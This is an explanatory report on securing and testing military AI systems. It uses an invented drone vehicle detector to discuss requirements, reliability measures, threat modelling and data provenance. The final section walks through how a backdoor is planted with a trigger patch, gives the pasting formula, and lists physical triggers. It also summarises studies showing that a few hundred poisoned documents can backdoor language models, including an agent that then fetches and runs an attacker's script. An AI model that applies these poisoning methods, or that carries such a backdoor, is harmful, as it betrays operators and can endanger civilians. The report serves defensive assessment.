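# Cybersecurity and reliability of military AI systems across the lifecycle

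## What security and reliability mean for a military AI system

A military AI system consists of a trained model and the hardware, software, data links and interfaces that host it. The model turns inputs into outputs, for example aerial photographs into the positions of vehicles. The system can fail because someone attacks it or because it meets conditions its developers didn't prepare it for. Traditionally, cybersecurity specialists deal with attackers, while reliability engineers and testers deal with breakdowns and difficult conditions. For AI systems the two jobs overlap considerably, because people can seldom tell from a wrong output what caused it.

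### One missed vehicle

This example and its figures are invented. A drone carries a camera and a model that detects military vehicles and marks them on an operator's screen. In a four-hour mission, the camera captures 2,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles and the rest are things like farm trucks, sheds and boulders. The model finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore finds 19 vehicles, misses one and raises about 20 false alarms (1% of 1,980), so roughly half of the marks on the screen are wrong, even though both percentages sound good.

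Suppose a patrol later reports that an armoured truck crossed the camera's view while the screen stayed blank. Perhaps a connector had worked loose and the camera dropped the frames with the truck in them. Perhaps the hardware worked, but snow had fallen overnight and all the training images came from summer. Someone may have tampered with the training data months earlier (data poisoning) so that the model ignores any vehicle with a certain marking. Or the crew may have covered the truck with a net whose pattern fools detectors of this type, which they could do without access to the drone's computer or any data.

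The operator sees the same blank screen in every case. It may also be that nothing unusual happened, since a detector that finds 95% of vehicles should miss about one in twenty, and there were twenty here. A single miss is very weak evidence that anything went wrong. But the right response depends on the cause. A technician can fix a connector in minutes. If snow was the cause, the detector needs new training images, or operators need an order not to rely on it in snow. If the training data were poisoned, every other model trained on them is suspect too. If the net was the cause, the best answer may be a second kind of sensor.

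### Reliability, robustness and cybersecurity

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. For hardware, this is simple to calculate. If the camera fails at random, on average once in 400 flying hours, the chance that it survives a four-hour mission is e^(−4/400), or about 99%. The stated conditions matter more for the detector than for the camera. They make up the detector's operating envelope, which is the terrain, weather, target types, connectivity and threat for which there is evidence that it works. The 95% figure does not apply in snow, for example, if nobody tested the detector there.

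Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or because of an adversary. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the term was missing from the guidance of the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The term now appears in the DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which records two usages. Some specialists mean that small changes in the input barely affect the output, and others mean that even the worst performance remains acceptable. A system can meet the first definition and fail the second. For example, a detector might still work in slight haze or from a slightly different angle, but miss every vehicle in snow.

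Cybersecurity protects three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. On the drone, confidentiality fails if an adversary copies the model and can then search it for blind spots. Integrity fails if someone alters the training images, the model file or the marks being sent to the screen. Availability fails if jamming cuts the link and the operator sees nothing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) states that confidentiality and integrity are often the primary objectives for AI systems, but that availability also matters because troops need the information in time.

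The patterned net fits this scheme poorly. Its makers did not break into any system, and the drone's files are unaltered. The Tailoring Guide still includes evasion of the model among the threats to AI systems, which seems right because an adversary caused the failure on purpose. It is also a robustness failure, so whoever divides the work between a security team and a test team has to decide explicitly who looks for it.

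### How a model learns, and what surrounds it

In ordinary software a programmer writes the procedure, whereas in machine learning developers set up training in which the model learns a procedure from a large number of examples and is corrected when its outputs are wrong. For the drone, they would collect aerial photographs, and people would label each one, for example as "military truck" or "no vehicle". The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. According to the Department of Defense's test Guidebook, computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them.

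Training begins with parameters that produce poor guesses. The model processes an image, a loss function scores how far its output lies from the label, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. This repeats across the whole collection, usually many times. In symbols, training searches for parameters *w* that make the average loss small:

(1/*N*) × Σ loss( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

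Here *N* is the number of training images, *x*ᵢ is one image, *y*ᵢ is its label and *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) is the model's output for it. Developers keep some labelled images out of this loop. They use a validation set to guide training and a separate test set to assess the finished model.

Nobody writes code that defines a truck in this process, so a reviewer has no definition to check. The developers can specify the data, the loss function and the tests the model must pass, but they cannot specify the right behaviour for every possible image, and the individual parameters generally have no meaning that a person could read. Training also minimises an average loss. If one image in ten thousand shows a vehicle half under a bridge, those images contribute almost nothing to that average, and the model can fail on all of them and still finish training with an excellent score.

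Physical equipment can also change behaviour abruptly, but engineers often know where this will happen. Physics predicts, for example, that aircraft will behave differently near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns test teams that, for most machine learning, no comparable theory predicts where performance will suddenly drop. These drops can occur intermittently throughout the operating envelope, not only at its edge, where a tester would naturally look.

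The model is only one component of the system. The system also includes the operator's screen, the radio link and the infrastructure layer, which is the computing environment that hosts the model and provides access control, logging and other protections. A detector that finds the truck is of little use if the mark arrives a minute late. The test Guidebook gives a dirty camera lens as one example of a change that can make an AI component less effective. So the system may perform worse than a model's 95% score on a laboratory test set suggests.

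Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, define the system even more broadly. They compare an AI-enabled system to an aircraft, which cannot operate without its designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots, and they point out that platforms that work individually may fail when connected. The narrower definition is more convenient for technical work, but the wider one helps identify failures that involve people, such as an operator who stops looking at the screen after repeated false alarms.

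### Chance and choice

Reliability engineers estimate how often a system will fail, while security specialists examine which failures an attacker could cause and what access and resources that would take. Suppose that one military truck in ten thousand happens to carry a roof rack that makes it invisible to the detector. Over 500 missions like the one above, the detector would meet 10,000 vehicles and miss about 500 of them for ordinary reasons. The roof rack would account for about one more miss, too few to justify spending money on a fix.

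Then an adversary finds out about the roof rack and fits it to all 20 trucks, and detection falls from 95% to zero in an afternoon. The earlier rate could not predict this because it depended on how many trucks had roof racks, which the adversary has changed. Good average performance, however carefully measured, is therefore not evidence of security.

Machine learning also complicates the reliability engineer's methods. Software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense cautions testers that neither software defects nor the errors of learned models follow traditional statistical failure-rate models. Ordinary test designs sample a limited number of conditions and interpolate between them, assuming that performance varies smoothly. These designs tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is. The Guidebook therefore recommends that testers characterise average and worst-case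 performance separately. Statistically designed trials may suit the average, but for the worst case the tester searches for failures step by step, using each result to choose the next attempt, much as an attacker would. The 95% is still a good estimate for a fixed model and a fixed mix of conditions.

Security and reliability involve different reasoning but share much of the same evidence. A test result applies only to the model file that was tested. If someone altered the file between the test range and the drone, the 95% describes a different model, so a claim about reliability depends on evidence of the file's integrity. The Department of Defense also wants the model retested after administrators repair a security weakness in the infrastructure layer, in case the repair has harmed the model's performance. Testers and security specialists both use records of where the data came from, which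 version ran on which day and what the camera saw, and an investigator will want all of these records after the system misses a truck.

### Phases of the lifecycle and the people in them

The Tailoring Guide covers an AI system's design and development, deployment and use, monitoring, and decommissioning. During design, the programme manager, who is responsible for cost, schedule and the finished product, agrees with the future users on what the drone must detect and where. Cybersecurity specialists should already be involved at this stage, because the programme could buy poisoned datasets, compromised hardware or a vulnerable cloud service.

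During development, the developer, often a contractor, gathers and labels the data, trains the model and builds the software around it. Testers carry out developmental testing during design and build to find faults and measure performance. They carry out operational testing with real users in realistic conditions to judge whether the system is fit for its mission. A detector can do well in developmental testing and badly in operational testing, for instance if operators cannot keep up with its false alarms.

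Before a US defence system may run, an authorising official must accept the cybersecurity risk of operating it and grant an authority to operate (ATO), with or without conditions. The Tailoring Guide states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance, but these metrics should inform risk decisions." The official who accepts the drone's security risk therefore does not vouch for its 95% performance figure, and someone else has to.

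Once the system is deployed, the commander decides when to use it and how much to trust it on a given day. Assaad and Hepworth want planners to define the commander's role at the start. In their example, a command-and-control system proposes responses to a threat and takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. A rule like this is easier to write into a plan than to add to finished software.

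In the monitoring phase, the cybersecurity team looks for intrusions and new vulnerabilities, while the system's owner watches for drift, a gradual loss of performance as real inputs move away from the training and test data. Decommissioning is easy to neglect. The Department of Defense advises that disposal should cover the model's data, parameters and test results as well as the hardware. An adversary who obtained a discarded copy of the drone's detector could practise attacking it, and the detector's replacement may well share some of the same weaknesses.

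The phases repeat and overlap. Each time the developer retrains the detector on snow, part of the system returns to development while the rest stays in service. Writers also divide the lifecycle differently. Assaad and Hepworth use four stages (plan, design, develop, deploy) and place maintenance under deployment, whereas *Principles into Practice*, a British tool to which the defence laboratory Dstl contributed, has separate headings for monitoring and decommissioning. The labels matter little as long as someone is responsible for each task.

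### The two DoD guides

The office of DoD's Chief Information Officer published version 1 of the Tailoring Guide in July 2024 and version 2 on 14 July 2025. The guide adapts the department's existing cybersecurity process to AI systems. Its appendix matches threats in each phase to security controls, with separate columns for the infrastructure layer and the model. Most significantly, version 2 added controls for assessing models. The guide covers AI systems that DoD organisations operate or that contractors operate for them, but it does not apply retroactively and sets no expectations for how well a system should perform.

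The office that oversees developmental testing issued the test Guidebook in February 2025 for government test teams. It covers the testing of datasets, models and the systems that contain them. It concentrates on machine learning because, to a tester, AI that only follows human-written rules is "just software". It leaves autonomous systems to a companion volume and a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. It also leaves AI-specific cyber risks to version 3.0 of a separate cyber testing guidebook, which the Tailoring Guide lists with a date of June 2025 and a web address that requires a DoD access card. Public readers therefore get little on security from the test Guidebook, and the security guide they can read does not cover performance.

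Both documents are guidance, so DoD organisations choose which of the suggested controls to apply. A separate, binding requirement is that every system be assessed and authorised. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a newer instruction in force since 8 September 2026, is somewhat stricter. It allows the department's proprietary software to be developed only with AI tools whose developers met the cybersecurity requirements in the Tailoring Guide. It also requires DoD organisations to define performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability", verify them before deployment and monitor them in operation. This second requirement appears under a heading about AI in software development, so its scope is somewhat debatable, but the wording is broad enough to cover the drone.

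A further complication is that the Tailoring Guide builds on the department's older Risk Management Framework, and the Department of War (2025) announced a new five-phase construct for managing cybersecurity risk two months after version 2 of the guide came out. Britain's main document has a firmer status. Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is titled a directive, and the ministry describes it as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

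### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The *assurance case* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, adds that others must be able to audit the argument and that it must state its assumptions. For the drone, the top claim might be that the detector finds at least 95% of military vehicles in open country in summer daylight. Two claims would support it. The first is that test flights showed this rate, with the flight records as evidence. The second is that the model on the drone is the one used in those tests, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file as evidence. The case might explicitly assume that the enemy has no net designed against this detector. If a patrol comes back with such a net, the people responsible can see at once which part of the argument no longer holds. The international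 standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software assurance: Assurance case*, prescribes the structure of an assurance case but sets no requirements for the quality of its contents, so a case can meet the standard and still rest on poor test flights.

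## Setting requirements that can be tested

The top claim of an assurance case should ideally be chosen before there is a detector to test. An army might ask for a drone that "detects targets as well as humans", wording that the Department of Defense's test Guidebook gives as an example of a requirement that is difficult to establish. The comparison could be with the best human or the average one, at their peak or on a typical day. People vary widely at such tasks, and the detector is sensitive to small changes in the scene, so two careful test teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same drone.

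The Guidebook also treats the use of AI as a design choice that does not belong in the requirement. For example, an army that needs to locate trucks but asks for "an AI-enabled detector" rules out a radar that might do the job better and gives testers nothing to measure.

For ordinary software, engineers write down what the system should do in each situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that this does not work for AI because the environment is too varied. It proposes that engineers instead describe what the system may encounter and how probable each thing is. Testers then draw cases from this description, which also serves as the requirements document. This should work well for weather and terrain, but it works less well for an enemy, who deliberately chooses the situations the system faces. A military programme therefore also has to write down the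 decision it is supporting, the failures it cannot accept and the attackers it expects.

### The decision and the failure

Requirements depend first on who will do what with the output. On the drone, an analyst sees a mark, zooms in and decides whether to report the vehicle to headquarters. The mark therefore has to arrive while the truck is still in view, and close enough to the truck for the analyst to find it. The detector produces about 39 marks in four hours, or one every six minutes, which seems manageable. Ten drones feeding the same screen would produce one every 37 seconds, probably too many to check.

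The next step is to define a mission failure. Missing one truck may not count as a failure. If the drone is there to warn of an approaching column, marking nine out of ten trucks is enough. If it is looking for a single missile launcher, one miss is a complete failure. Ten trucks under the same snow, or the same type of net, are likely to be missed together, so the chance of missing a whole column can't be found by multiplying the 5% miss rate for each truck. That calculation gives a chance of about one in ten trillion, but it assumes that the misses are independent.

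The definition of failure should describe the effect, not the cause. "No mark within ten seconds of a column coming into view" is a failure whether a loose connector, snow or an enemy caused it. If the contract excludes enemy action, operators have to establish the cause of every miss before counting it, and they often can't. The definition should also cover a dead radio link. A blank screen should mean that the detector found nothing, so the system must show the analyst when marks have stopped arriving for some other reason.

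### The operating envelope

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends that every performance requirement state its operating envelope as a list of explicit conditions, including the state of the camera. For the drone, the requirement "finds 95% of military vehicles" might apply in daylight, over open country without snow, with visibility above five kilometres, at altitudes between 300 and 600 metres, and with a clean lens. Testers can then examine each part of the envelope separately. If the detector fails at 600 metres, the programme can retrain it or lower the maximum altitude without having to settle whether the system as a whole works.

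A list of conditions doesn't stop the drone from flying into snow, where the detector will keep producing marks, or none, without warning that conditions have changed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore requires the system around the model to ensure that the model receives only inputs from the domain its developers defined. On the drone, a check could compare each image with the training data and warn the analyst when the two look too different. The check needs its own thresholds because, like the detector, it can miss things and raise false alarms.

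The mission should set the operating envelope, rather than what the detector already does well, and the programme should record any part it can't meet as a shortfall. An envelope that excludes snow may describe the detector accurately, but it is of little use to an army that expects to fight in Norway in January. Conditions that the enemy controls need particular care. A requirement that assumes no camouflage would be easier to meet, but the army can't ensure that the enemy uses none.

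### Mean time between failures

For hardware, the usual measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that the equipment works for a time *t* without failing is

R(*t*) = exp(−*t*/MTBF)

With an MTBF of 100 hours, the chance of a failure in any given minute is about 1 in 6,000. A four-hour mission lasts 240 minutes, so the chance of completing it without a failure is (1 − 1/6,000)²⁴⁰, or about 96%. The formula gives the same answer, since exp(−4/100) is 0.961. The same equipment has only a 37% chance, or exp(−1), of running for 100 hours without a failure.

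Failure rates add when the mission needs every component. Suppose the drone's camera and computer each have an MTBF of 400 hours and its radio has one of 200. The combined failure rate is 1/400 + 1/400 + 1/200, or 1/100 per hour. Over four hours, the camera is 99% reliable, but the three components together are only 96% reliable.

Assuming a constant failure rate means assuming that a radio with 500 hours of use is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Engineers often accept this for equipment in the middle of its life, but it is wrong for new units with manufacturing faults and for worn bearings.

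The formula gives meaningless results for the detector because the MTBF changes with the number of vehicles in view, even when the model is unchanged. With 20 vehicles in a four-hour mission, the detector misses about one, so the MTBF is four hours. Over a busy road with 200 vehicles, it misses ten, and the MTBF falls to 24 minutes. Over empty desert, it misses nothing, and the MTBF is infinite. The detector's misses also don't depend on time in the way the formula assumes. A truck that it cannot recognise under its net stays undetected however long the drone watches.

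*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives the civilian example of a pedestrian detector connected to a car's brakes. The detector may fail because of the pedestrian's size or clothing, the lighting or the weather, none of which depends on how long the car has been running. So the drone programme should set a mean time between failures (MTBF) for the camera, computer and radio, but count the model's errors per object under stated conditions.

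### Thresholds and the base rate

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems but excludes generative AI, requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. It leaves the requirements process to set the values that the model must reach. The drone shows why the choice of measure matters. Its detector finds 95% of real vehicles (its recall), but only 19/(19 + 20), or 49%, of its marks are right (its precision).

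Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The detector gets 19 vehicles and 1,960 other objects right, so its accuracy is 1,979 out of 2,000, or 98.95%. A detector that never marked anything would get all 1,980 other objects right and score 99%, so a programme that bought on accuracy alone would choose it.

Precision is so low because the false alarms come from a much larger group. One percent of 1,980 objects is about as many as 95% of 20. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are military vehicles (the base rate), then

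precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same detector therefore looks very different in different places:

| Military vehicles among 2,000 objects | Correct marks | False marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.8 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 18.0 | 91% |

A precision threshold is of little use unless it specifies the mix of objects it applies to. A contractor could reach 91% with this detector by testing it next to a tank park, where more of the objects are targets. To reach 90% at the original base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%, or two false marks per mission.

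### When the output cues a weapon

An analyst at the screen can dismiss a false mark in perhaps half a minute, but missing a truck may mean that no warning is given. The army would be sensible to require high recall and accept false marks as long as they do not overload the analyst.

Now suppose each mark sends coordinates to an armed drone whose operator approves the strike. A false mark can lead to a farmer's death, while a missed truck may well turn up again later. If 99 marks in 100 must be right, with recall and base rate unchanged, the detector can flag only about one in 10,000 other objects. That is roughly one false mark in five missions, compared with 100 today. Developers can get part of the way by raising the score required to display a mark, but the detector will then miss more real vehicles. A recall of 70% might be acceptable for this use.

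The category may also have to change. If it is "military vehicle", marking a military ambulance or a friendly truck counts as a correct detection. This does little harm when an analyst uses the detector, but a requirement for a weapon must either count such detections as errors or assign another part of the system to filter them out.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US policy on these cases, with guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy* quotes the 2012 version, which defined an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. That version listed jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes alongside unanticipated battlefield situations, so it too covered harm whether or not an enemy caused it.

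The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the Guidebook, programmes should turn this into a testable hypothesis. For example, testers could plant marks on civilian vehicles and test whether operators with a realistic workload reject at least 99% of those marks before the time for approval runs out. A weapon requirement should also name the version of the directive it follows, because the wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

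### Rating the impact of a security failure

US defence organisations decide how much protection a system needs separately from its performance thresholds, by rating the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. The underlying federal standard, FIPS 199, has three levels: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The ratings guide the choice of security controls. They measure only consequences, so a high rating does not imply that an attack is likely.

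The Department of Defense's Tailoring Guide bases the ratings on the mission and the information involved. It urges system owners to identify that information early and track it throughout its life. For the drone, that information is training images, model parameters, live video, marks and logs. The parameters need a rating too, although they look like a meaningless file of numbers.

The analyst's version could plausibly be rated moderate for all three properties. If someone alters a mark, the analyst can still check it against the video, and if the link fails, headquarters has other sources. When marks from the same model file cue a weapon, integrity rises to high, because an altered coordinate can send a strike to the wrong place. Availability might stay moderate if the strike can wait, but it would be high if the same file ran on a drone that warns a convoy of an ambush.

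This matters because armies find new uses for equipment they already own. The Department of Defense recommends reviewing the ratings at least at every reauthorisation. It would be even better to review them as soon as someone proposes connecting the marks to the artillery network.

### Listing the attackers with ATLAS

Threat modelling identifies who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they could do with it. It should produce a list of attacks the system must withstand and a list of attacks whose risk the programme accepts. A common starting point is *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The Tailoring Guide relies heavily on ATLAS, so a gap in the catalogue can easily become a gap in a programme's controls.

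Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. The tactics are divided into techniques, the specific ways to achieve those aims. Fourteen tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and staging an attack on it, are specific to AI. Access can range from full knowledge of a model's internals to only being able to reach the physical place where the system collects its data.

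The crew with the patterned net has only the last kind of access. They might first search research papers to learn what type of detector the army uses. They could then download a similar public model and test net designs on it until one works. Finally, they hang the net on the truck. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it difficult to counter. The army's security logs would not record any of it, so the programme has to require that either the detector or a second sensor can cope with such nets.

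ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity, as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It labels acquiring public models and data "realized", but learning from journal and conference papers only "feasible". These labels summarise public evidence about AI systems in general. A state with a good intelligence service may have done things that nobody has reported, so a "feasible" label alone isn't enough reason to leave a technique off a military list.

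A second set of labels gives the type of system. The drone's detector is a "predictive AI" system, but the techniques for searching published research appear only under "enterprise". A team that filters the catalogue for predictive AI would miss those techniques, which are the first step of the attack with the net.

The list becomes testable when it describes the attacker's means and sets a threshold. For example, "Against an adversary who knows the type of detector but not its parameters, and who can cover a vehicle with printed fabric, the system shall find 80% of vehicles." The Department of Defense requires live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality, to cover data poisoning, interrogation (probing a model with queries), evasion and extraction. A programme should therefore write at least one such requirement for each of these attacks.

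### Requirements that conflict

One specialist's sensible requirement can make another's impossible to meet. Suppose the analyst needs every mark within two seconds, and the camera, model and screen together take one second. The security team wants an encrypted link. A modern processor can encrypt a short message very quickly, but the drone and the ground station must first agree on keys, and may have to do so again whenever the link drops. If that takes two exchanges over a satellite connection at 0.6 seconds each, the mark arrives after 2.2 seconds at best. The programme could relax the limit to five seconds after a lost link, or choose a method that keeps the old keys valid. Either way, it should require testers to measure response time with encryption switched on.

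Logging conflicts with the need to stay hidden. An investigator would like a complete record of the mission, but transmitting one gives the enemy a steady radio signal to locate. Sending only the pictures around each mark would reduce the traffic but omit the truck that the detector missed, which is what the investigator most needs to see. Four hours of video at five megabits per second is nine gigabytes, which is a lot to transmit over a military radio but little to store. The drone could therefore keep the video on board and send only the marks. The army would then lose the video from any drone that fails to return, and it would have to encrypt the storage in case the enemy finds the wreck.

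The Guidebook points out that recording equipment also takes up space, weight and power, although it can be very valuable throughout a system's life. Not every demand can be met, so somebody needs the authority to trade one against another. The Guidebook expects fuller testing of AI systems to allow trades in which a system misses one minimum but exceeds expectations elsewhere and the mission still succeeds. For example, a detector with 93% recall and three false marks might well serve the analyst better than one with 95% recall and twenty false marks.

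### A testable version

The army's original sentence, "detects targets as well as humans", could now read as follows (the figures are invented):

> In daylight, over open country without snow, with visibility above five kilometres and from 300 to 600 metres, the system shall mark at least 95% of vehicles of the listed types, and at least 85% of each type, within two seconds of their coming into view, with encryption on. In a mission with 20 such vehicles and 1,980 other objects in the stated mix, it shall raise no more than 20 false marks on average. It shall warn the analyst within ten seconds when operating conditions fall outside those stated here.

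Any of these figures may turn out to be a poor choice, but a test team can show whether the system meets them. The 85% floor prevents a good average from hiding a vehicle type that the detector never finds. Separate sentences would cover the hardware's mean time between failures (MTBF) and the attackers.

The Guidebook says testers should check at this stage that the programme can afford the evidence needed to show a requirement is met, since very demanding thresholds can take too many trials. Better test facilities may help. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are looking for a system that would continuously assess new models against "mission-specific benchmarks". Someone will still have to define the benchmarks for each mission.

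### AI readiness levels

Programmes also need to judge how mature a technology is before they commit to it. The usual scale is the technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1, where researchers have observed basic principles, to 9, where the actual system has worked successfully in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that this scale is misleading for AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The criticism is fair, because the drone could reach level 7 after a demonstration on a single clear day.

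Under one proposal, an AI system should also meet five criteria. Alignment means that the system's behaviour stays within the commander's intent and the rules of engagement, and justified confidence means that test evidence supports trust in the system. Governance covers oversight and control of model versions, data readiness covers the quality and coverage of the data, and human readiness covers users' training and procedures. A system that is weak on one criterion could still be deployed in an urgent case, provided the shortfall is known and someone has a plan to deal with it.

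Browne and Bailey consider the framework feasible because evaluators already have scenario tests, dataset statistics and training records. But their definitions of the criteria set no pass marks, so two assessors could disagree about the drone just as they could about "as well as humans". They concede that alignment is partly a value judgement, that governance reviews can turn into box-checking and that assessments of human readiness can be subjective. None of the five criteria is devoted to cybersecurity. Testing includes hostile inputs and data quality includes poisoned data, but no criterion clearly covers a stolen model or an altered file.

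Data readiness looks the most useful of the five because assessors must name a mission to rate it. In one of Browne and Bailey's examples, a drone whose vision model has seen only summer images gets a low rating for winter operations. A programme manager can respond by collecting winter images. A single overall level would hide the problem and would go out of date as soon as an enemy produced a better net. The five criteria are therefore more useful as headings for a review, each with its evidence and operating envelope, than as a replacement scale from 1 to 9.

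## Securing data, suppliers and training

Suppose the drone programme collects 10,000 images (again an invented figure) to prepare its detector for winter. A contractor labels the images. A developer downloads a model that another organisation has trained, adapts it to the new images with free software libraries, and stores the finished file until the army loads it onto the drone. Anyone who can tamper with one of these steps may be able to control the detector without touching the drone. The programme therefore has to protect every step and keep records so that an outsider can check its work.

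### From the camera to the training set

An enemy can tamper with training data before any image is taken. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, lists camouflage and deception among the ways to poison training data. For example, an enemy who knows that drones are collecting images could park trucks under one type of net for weeks. Labellers would see only the nets and enter "no vehicle", so the detector would learn to treat such nets as background. Checking the labels against patrol reports of what was under the nets would expose the trick.

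Once the images are files, someone with access can add to them, swap them or change their labels. The main control is provenance, a record of where each image came from and what has happened to it since. For a winter image, the record would give the camera, date and place, everyone who copied, cropped or labelled the image, and a cryptographic fingerprint. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from the file. Changing one pixel changes the number, so anyone who recomputes it can see that the file has changed. The Department of Defense lists provenance among its suggested controls for AI models, along with a check that acquired items are genuine and unaltered. But a fingerprint can only be used to detect changes made after it was computed. If the contractor computes fingerprints when the images arrive at its office, it can't use them to detect changes made during the week the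 images spent on a memory card in a truck.

The programme should check labels separately. Suppose someone at the contractor has deleted the truck labels from 50 of the 10,000 images. A second person who checks 200 images at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 600 raises the chance to about 95%. If the attacker altered only ten images, checking 600 would more likely than not find none. The programme should record which images were checked, who checked them and how often they disagreed with the original labels.

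These records probably help with reliability more often than they catch an attacker. Most of the wrong labels a second person finds will be honest mistakes. The dates and places can show that no image was taken in below-freezing weather, which the National Academies give as an example of why a model fails. They can also show that pictures of the same truck, taken seconds apart, are in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial imagery. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, expected it to be less accurate on images from regions missing from its training data, which they could predict only because they knew where the training images came from.

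### How a backdoor works

Some data poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary tests can reveal that. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *DeBackdoor* (2025) traces the method to an attack called BadNets, which used a small patch as its trigger. Against the drone, it could work like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an orange square on a vehicle's roof, and a result, such as no mark on the screen.
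2. The attacker takes 200 training images of military trucks, pastes the square onto each truck and deletes the truck's label.
3. The developer trains the detector on all 10,000 images. On ordinary images, marking a truck lowers the loss. On the 200 altered images, marking it raises the loss, because the label is missing. Only the orange square reliably separates the two groups, so the parameters shift until the square suppresses the mark.
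4. Months later, the enemy paints orange squares on its trucks.

In *DETOUR* (2026), which studies backdoors in object detectors, the pasting step is

*x*′ = *x* · (1 − *m*) + *t* · *m*

Here *x* is the original image, *t* is the trigger pattern and *m* is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The developer then minimises the average loss over clean and altered images together. The training code is normal, so reviewing it would not reveal the attack.

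The backdoored detector passes its accuracy test because no truck in the test images has an orange square. It finds 95% of the trucks, as a sound detector would. If the programme instead splits the poisoned collection at random into a training set and a test set, about 2% of the test images will show a truck with an orange square and no label. The scoring software counts a correct answer when the detector leaves these trucks unmarked, so the backdoored detector scores slightly better than a sound one. Test data should therefore come from a separate source, and the people who handle the training data should not be able to change the test data.

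Testers can't try every possible trigger. Twenty colours, twenty shapes and a hundred positions make 40,000 combinations, and the attacker may have used something outside that set, such as a tarpaulin. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable and put more weight on making the attack hard to carry out.

A square painted on a truck is a less reliable trigger than one pasted into an image, because distance, light and mud change how it looks. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that triggers which require image editing are less effective in the real world, but that researchers have made a backdoor work with a T-shirt. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists Post-it notes, cargo carrier bags and exercise balls as physical triggers, all of which would fit on an army truck.

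### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to express poisoning as a share of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe because an attacker would need to plant an enormous amount of material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

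The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

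The researchers compared text generated with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable each token is) by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with rises above 200, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The pattern was the same when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

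Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive that training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

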